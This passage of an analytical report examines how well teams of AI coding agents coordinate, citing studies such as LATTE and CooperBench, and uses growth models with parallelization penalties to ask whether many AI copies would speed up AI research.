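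| Two agents, full AgentRoom | 0.669 |
| Three agents, full AgentRoom | 0.553 |
| Four agents, full AgentRoom | 0.489 |

Merging separate copies did worse than using one agent because the software kept the later version whenever both agents had written the same file. One agent's unfinished file could replace the other's complete one.

AgentRoom's clearest benefit was that fewer runs ended with an agent writing a short placeholder and quitting. Across four tasks and three models, this happened in 31% of runs with one agent and 5% with two. But a pair has two chances to avoid this outcome, so if each agent quit independently 31% of the time, both would quit in less than 10% of runs.

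The single agent had the same time limit as the pair but only about half the computation. A fairer baseline would let it try twice and keep the better program. If the scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the better of two attempts has an average score of

μ + σ/√π = 0.544 + 0.222/1.772 = 0.669

This equals AgentRoom's score, although someone would have to identify which program is better. The second attempt could therefore account for the whole gain over a single agent.

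The claim tool may still be better than ordinary messages. In a small test on a harder task, one of two teams that announced their claims in messages failed, because both agents announced claims at the same time and neither noticed the conflict. All seven teams with the tool succeeded.

### Task graphs that change during the work

In the large projects, people redesigned the system when a division of work failed. *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (Mieczkowski, Ku and colleagues, 2026) introduces LATTE to let agents revise the division themselves. Its agents share a dependency graph of subtasks that also records which agent has each one and whether it is finished.

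A lead agent draws the first graph but doesn't edit the code. The software then finds the frontier, the set of unassigned subtasks whose inputs are ready. In the online returns feature, the frontier would first contain only the definition of a return record, and then the database table, the customer's form and the emails. The lead can assign these subtasks, or idle workers can claim them. With F subtasks on the frontier and W workers, at most min(F, W) workers can start new subtasks at once.

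Workers can add subtasks they discover. In one test, a team had to analyze employee records whose column names had no obvious meaning. The worker that cleaned the data could find out what the columns contained and then add analyses for others to do in parallel. If a worker does nothing for four rounds, the software alerts the lead, which can give the subtask to another worker. The lead can also request a check of a risky result.

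Mieczkowski and colleagues compared LATTE with four other designs on data analysis, debugging and extending a software library. They did 300 runs, each with a team of five agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.2. The table shows average tokens and times for successful runs.

| Design | Accuracy | Tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| LATTE | 80% | 148,000 | 3.5 min |
| Decentralized | 74% | 419,000 | 3.7 min |
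| Lead and workers, no graph | 70% | 379,000 | 5.9 min |
| Fixed graph | 58% | 297,000 | 6.0 min |
| MetaGPT | 34% | 397,000 | 11.5 min |

LATTE was not significantly more accurate than the decentralized team, but it used about a third as many tokens. Its agents overwrote each other's work 4.3 times per run, compared with 35.4 times in decentralized teams and 22.8 in teams with a lead but no graph. The study did not compare LATTE with a single agent, and Mieczkowski and colleagues acknowledge that planning may take more effort than it saves on short tasks that one agent could handle.

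LATTE's advantage over a fixed graph depended on how much the team knew at the start. On the debugging task, where agents might have to fix one function before they could test another, LATTE scored 100% and the fixed graph 44%. On the library task, where the agents knew all the required functions in advance, both scored 40%. The fixed-graph teams also could not reassign stalled work or let idle agents claim subtasks, so some of LATTE's advantage on debugging may come from recovering from failures rather than from discovering dependencies.

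## Whether weak agreement or task structure sets the limit

Carlini's agents were stuck on the Linux kernel until Carlini divided the task differently, so task structure can evidently hold back capable agents. But researchers disagree about the main reason agent teams fall short, and their explanations have different implications for better models and larger teams.

### Weak social skill, poor design or the wrong task

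Khatua and colleagues blame a lack of social intelligence. In their tests, agents occasionally divided roles or negotiated well without being told to, which suggests that the ability exists but is unreliable. Better prompts helped only slightly, so they recommend training that rewards successful cooperation.

Khatua and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, a reason why agents make such poor use of what their partners tell them. Training teaches models to be wary of claims they can't check, which is sensible when a user may be trying to mislead them. But an agent with a separate copy of the code can't check its partner's reports and has to trust them.

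Cemri and colleagues, who compiled the MAST list of failure modes, put more weight on system design. On this view, capable agents can fail together in a badly designed system, just as capable people can fail in a badly run company.

Kim and colleagues attribute gains and losses to how well a team's structure fits its task. The same models in the same structures did better than a single agent on financial analysis and worse on planning, so neither the models nor the structures can fully explain the results.

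These explanations overlap. Khatua and colleagues note that all their examples of failure involve partial observability, where each agent is unsure what its partner has done. This uncertainty depends on the setup as well as on the agents. In practice, the disagreement is about whether to change the models' training, the team's setup or the choice of tasks.

### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | If models improve | If someone assigns the work in advance | If someone redivides the task |
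|---|---|---|---|
| Weak social skill | Teams catch up with single agents only if training covers cooperation | Teams improve, because agents have less to negotiate | Teams improve if agents have fewer things to settle |
| Poor design | Teams keep failing in similar ways until someone changes the design | Teams improve if poor assignment was the flaw | Teams improve if poor division was the flaw |
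| Mismatch with the task | Single agents improve too, so fewer tasks favor teams | Teams improve on parallel tasks but not on sequential ones | Teams improve if more of the work becomes parallel |

Results from newer models don't settle the question. In the CooperBench rerun, pairs of GPT-5.5 agents that could interact only by exchanging messages still succeeded about half as often as a single agent. This result fits the social explanation if GPT-5.5 had no special training in cooperation. It also fits the design explanation, because the agents were as isolated as before.

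The gap between teams and single agents can also grow because a model gets better at the tasks themselves. Khatua and colleagues found the largest gap on tasks of medium difficulty. On the hardest tasks, the single agent rarely succeeds either, so a pair can't do much worse. Some of these tasks are only moderately hard for a better model, so its gap may be wider even if it cooperates as well as the old model did.

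Clearer evidence comes from experiments in which Mieczkowski and colleagues assigned work in advance. This made teams faster, so agents did lose time by organizing themselves. However, teams with assigned work still gained almost nothing on highly serial projects, as the mismatch explanation predicts.

Redividing the kernel task supports both the design and mismatch explanations. CooperBench provides some evidence for the social skill explanation, because its agents were free to redivide their two features. One agent could have sent its feature description to the other and let it write all the code, which would have come close to the solo baseline. Pairs that did worse than a single agent therefore failed to choose a division that was available to them, though the prompt's emphasis on separate line ranges may have discouraged them from choosing it.

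Neither poor social skill nor task structure alone explains all these results. Access to a partner's code doubled the success rate of pairs in the pilot, which would not have happened if poor social skill were the only problem. Teams also slowed down a lot when they chose their own subtasks, and task structure alone can't account for this because the projects were the same.

### Splitting the shortfall into three parts

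We can separate some of these causes by measuring a team's speed under different conditions. Let N be the number of agents and B the highest speedup that the task's dependencies allow. Let S<sub>pre</sub> be the speedup when someone assigns the work in advance, and S<sub>self</sub> the speedup when the agents organize themselves. Then

S<sub>self</sub> / N = (B / N) × (S<sub>pre</sub> / B) × (S<sub>self</sub> / S<sub>pre</sub>)

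In a hypothetical example, ten agents work on a task that would take one agent 600 minutes and has a critical path of 100 minutes.

| Condition | Time | Speedup | Share of the previous speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly divisible work | 60 min | 10 | – |
| Limit set by the dependencies | 100 min | 6 | 60% |
| Work assigned in advance | 150 min | 4 | 67% |
| Agents organize themselves | 300 min | 2 | 50% |

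The fall from 10 to 6 comes from the order of the subtasks. The fall from 6 to 4 comes from merging, slow agents and imperfect assignments. The fall from 4 to 2 comes from negotiation, duplicated work and conflicting edits, and better social skill would most directly reduce this last part.

If the agents organized themselves as well as the advance plan does, the team's speedup would double from 2 to 4. A new division of the work that cut the critical path to 50 minutes would raise the limit on speedup to 10, and the actual speedup would be 3.3 if the other two shares stayed the same. For these ten agents, better agreement would increase speed slightly more than the new division would.

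Task structure matters more in a larger team. With 100 agents and the original division, the limit is still 6, so even with perfect agreement the team would produce only as much as six agents.

Mieczkowski and colleagues' results allow a rough version of this split. Their teams had two to five agents, or 3.5 on average. If all 20 functions in a project take equally long, the median limit on speedup across their projects and team sizes is 2.0. The observed median speedups were 1.36 with assigned work and 0.88 with self-organization. The limit is therefore 57% of the average team size, the speedup with assigned work is 68% of the limit, and the speedup with self-organization is 65% of the speedup with assigned work, so the three parts of the shortfall were about equally large.

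This result depends on how we calculate the limit. Amdahl's formula gives a median limit of 1.55, and the shares become 44%, 88% and 65%, which gives the dependencies a larger role. The researchers also chose the dependencies themselves, so the split could be very different in other projects. The calculation covers only time, but self-organizing teams also failed more tests.

### Why the causes interact

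Task structure and agreement are partly the same problem, because interdependence determines how many decisions agents have to agree on. Suppose the parts of a project fit together only if agents agree on k decisions, such as field names and time zones. If they agree on each decision with probability a, independently of the others, all the parts fit with probability a<sup>k</sup>.

| Decisions to match | 95% matched | 97.5% matched | 99% matched |
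|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 95% | 98% |
| 10 | 60% | 78% | 90% |
| 20 | 36% | 60% | 82% |

If agents must match on 20 decisions and have a 95% chance of matching on each, they succeed 36% of the time. Halving either the number of decisions or the error rate increases this to 60%. Raising the match rate from 95% to 99% adds 46 percentage points with 20 decisions but only 8 with two. The same weakness in agreement can therefore do little harm on one task but make agents usually fail at another, which may be why teams of similar models do well at web research and badly at programming in pairs.

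The order of steps sets a separate limit. Agents can't test code that nobody has written, however well they agree. Agreement can still shorten the critical path, because agents that settle their interfaces early can start more subtasks at the same time.

### The argument about many copies

An AI company could run far more copies of a model than it could hire researchers. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that soon after AI can automate AI research, automated researchers will outnumber the leading human ones by orders of magnitude. It expects much faster AI progress as a result. The evidence on agent teams suggests an argument against expecting too much from these numbers:

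1. More copies speed up a project only if they can do different useful work at the same time and combine the results.
2. Today's teams often do this badly.
3. The main causes are dependencies within tasks, separate contexts and shared errors, which more capable copies would also have.
4. AI research has many such dependencies.
5. Large numbers of more capable copies will therefore achieve much less than their number suggests.

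The first premise is the most secure. Trammell (2026) compares research with ordinary production in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. A company that doubles all the inputs to a factory can make at least twice as many goods, but two research teams that make the same discovery produce little more than one team would.

The second premise is true of many experiments, but most of them used fewer than ten agents on tasks whose parts were closely linked. Cursor kept about 2,000 agents working on a web browser, though nobody knows how much of their work was necessary.

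The third premise is the weakest. Broken promises and conflicting edits look like faults that better training or shared code could reduce. Only the dependencies between tasks are clearly unrelated to the model's ability, and even they can change if the work is divided differently.

The fourth premise is partly true. Researchers can run many experiments at the same time, but the results of one round often determine what is worth trying in the next. Trammell gives the example of speeding up production at a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, make and test improvements over several rounds.

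The premises support only a weak form of the conclusion, because they give a reason to expect some shortfall but don't determine its size. A project that can use six agents today might be able to use six thousand with better tools.

### New divisions, faster copies and shared memory

More capable copies might find better ways to divide research. In Trammell's factory example, an accurate simulator of the production line would let engineers test many changes in parallel. Trammell calls such tools and methods "parallelization technology" and includes Anthropic's agent teams among them.

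However, some steps have to wait for an experiment to finish. Training a model is a long sequence of computations, many of which depend on earlier results. With more chips, a company can run more experiments at once, but it needs faster chips or other technical advances to shorten each one.

Trying every possible version of a model at once is not feasible either. A model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2<sup>10 trillion</sup> possible versions even if each parameter were a single bit. Trammell calculates that light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross the storage needed for all of them.

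Another objection is that copies could be faster as well as more numerous. Faster thinking shortens the critical path, which extra copies alone can't do. Suppose a chain of research steps takes 60 days of thinking and 30 days of experiments. Copies that think ten times as fast would finish in 36 days, a speedup of 2.5. Even instant thinking could not raise the speedup above 3 unless the researchers also ran shorter or fewer experiments.

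Copies could also share memory. A new copy can start with the same context as an experienced one, and all copies can read the same code and experiment logs. This would avoid many of the losses at handoffs. Trammell expects that replacing human researchers with AI could bring a large one-time increase in how many researchers can usefully work together.

But shared memory also spreads mistakes. Copies that start with the same wrong assumption are likely to pursue the same bad idea. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

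Shared errors matter most when progress depends on judgment or new ideas. A hundred copies of a model that each translate a different file don't need to be diverse. Trammell expects that further training could eventually make teams of AI researchers more diverse than human teams. The need to wait for experiments is therefore a stronger objection to the optimists' view than shared errors are.

### The parallelization penalty

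Economists usually represent the diminishing value of additional researchers with an exponent. In a growth model that Charles Jones published in 1995, technology A improves at the rate

dA/dt = θ × L<sup>λ</sup> × A<sup>φ</sup>

Here L is the number of researchers and θ is a constant. The exponent φ describes how existing technology affects the search for new ideas. The exponent λ sets the parallelization penalty, which economists also call the "stepping on toes" effect because researchers may duplicate each other's work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. A smaller λ means a larger penalty.

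*Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* explains why Jones rejected earlier models. The number of researchers had grown even faster than the population over the last century, but economic growth had not sped up.

The table shows how much effective research effort increases when the number of researchers grows.

| Exponent λ | 10 times as many researchers | 100 times as many | 10,000 times as many |
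|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5.0 | 25 | 631 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.5 |

At an exponent of 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers provide only ten times the effective effort. Making each researcher a hundred times faster would provide a hundred times the effort, because each one does a hundred times as much in sequence. Ten copies at ten times human speed would therefore count as about 32 human researchers, compared with 10 for a hundred copies at human speed. This assumes that experiments also run faster, so it overstates the advantage of speed.

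In 2023, Open Philanthropy published a forecasting model by Tom Davidson (not the Davidson of the maze experiments). The model estimates that going from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them will take a median of about three years. It sets the exponent to 0.7 by default.

*Increased Parallelization Penalty, All Else Equal, Adds 5 Years to Timeline* reports that lowering the exponent to 0.1 delays full automation from 2040 to about 2045 with Davidson's best-guess settings, and by only two years with the more aggressive settings. These delays are small for such a severe penalty, probably because some of the model's progress comes from higher spending on training, which requires no additional researchers.

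Davidson's model also includes shortages that extra copies can't fix. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI workers without additional equipment would speed up progress in computer hardware about a hundredfold. In software research, the scarce input is computing power for experiments.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) treats the two problems separately. It applies an exponent of about 0.5 to the amount of coding work, so a hundredfold increase counts as tenfold. It then combines the result with computing power for experiments, so research as a whole speeds up less than tenfold if that computing power stays fixed.

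A shortage of computing power can look exactly like a parallelization penalty. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines how well additional researchers can make up for a lack of computing power, which it measures with the elasticity of substitution σ. In the case σ = 1, research output is

K<sup>γ</sup> × L<sup>1−γ</sup>

where K is the computing power for research and L is the amount of cognitive work. If γ is 0.5 and K stays fixed, a hundred times as much cognitive work raises output tenfold. This is the same result as with λ = 0.5, although no copy has repeated another's work.

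If σ is below 1, output has a ceiling. For example, with σ = 0.5 and equal weights on both inputs, unlimited copies could only double the output of a laboratory with fixed computing power. If σ is above 1, enough copies can make up for any shortage.

Newer growth models give different results. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, simulated full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors. Growth became explosive within six years, and bottlenecks did not prevent this as long as automation advanced fast enough. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, expect slower acceleration because of "weak links", the tasks that improve least and hold back the rest. The two papers disagree largely about how quickly AI can take over those tasks.

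Trammell objects to a more basic assumption in the standard models. With a constant exponent, enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. With an exponent of 0.5, a trillion times as many researchers would provide a million times the effective effort. Trammell instead assumes a ceiling on how many researchers can usefully work together at a given level of technology.

A constant exponent can be misleading because, under Amdahl's law, the exponent falls as agents are added. If 90% of a task is parallel, going from one agent to 10 multiplies the speed by 5.3, an exponent of 0.72. Going from 10 to 100 multiplies it by only 1.74, an exponent of 0.24. From 100 to 1,000, the exponent is 0.03. Extrapolating from the exponent for small teams would therefore greatly overestimate the speedup from large ones.

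In Trammell's model, better technology can raise the ceiling, and the outcome depends on how fast it does so:

- If the ceiling rises at least as fast as the research effort, the results of the standard models still hold.
- If it rises more slowly than the effort but faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates without limit, but later.
- If it rises only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may make growth faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

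Trammell doesn't claim to know which case applies. Estimates of how fast AI software has improved aren't enough to settle this, because they don't measure how fast the ceiling is rising.

### Whether human estimates apply to copies

Even for human researchers, the exponent is hard to estimate. If the number of researchers grows at a steady rate n, Jones's equation gives a steady rate of technological growth

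g = λn / (1 − φ)

Long-run growth therefore reveals the ratio λ/(1 − φ), but not λ itself. Suppose the number of researchers grows by 4% a year and technology by 2%. These rates fit both a world with no parallelization penalty (λ = 1) in which ideas quickly get harder to find (φ = −1) and a world in which λ is 0.5 and φ is 0. But if the number of researchers suddenly rose a hundredfold, progress would at first be 100 times as fast in the first world and 10 times as fast in the second.

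Copies might have a smaller penalty than people, because some of the human penalty may come from hiring less able researchers as a field grows, while every copy is equally able. Human researchers also need years of education, and competing companies keep results secret from each other. Trammell points out that AI models presumably won't leave a laboratory to start a competitor.

The penalty could also be larger. People spread out over many ideas because they differ in their training and interests. A thousand copies with the same information may choose the same experiment unless something assigns them different ones. A company could also add copies within days, before anyone had developed the tools to coordinate them, whereas the number of human researchers grew over decades.

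Existing experiments with agents don't give a single exponent to replace the human estimates, because the exponent depends heavily on the task and on who assigns the work. For an average team of 3.5 agents, the speedups that Mieczkowski and colleagues measured with assigned work correspond to exponents of about 0.63 on highly parallel projects and 0.10 on highly serial ones. Across all projects, self-organizing teams had an exponent of about −0.10, meaning they were slower than one agent. These figures describe small programming tasks rather than research.

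Trammell proposes a more direct test. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as making the training of a small language model more efficient, and measure their progress over a fixed period. They could see at what group size additional agents mostly duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools change that size. They could also examine past improvements to the same training process. If the improvements work independently of each other, different agents could have found them at the same time, but if each one helps only in combination with earlier ones, agents would probably have had to find them in sequence.
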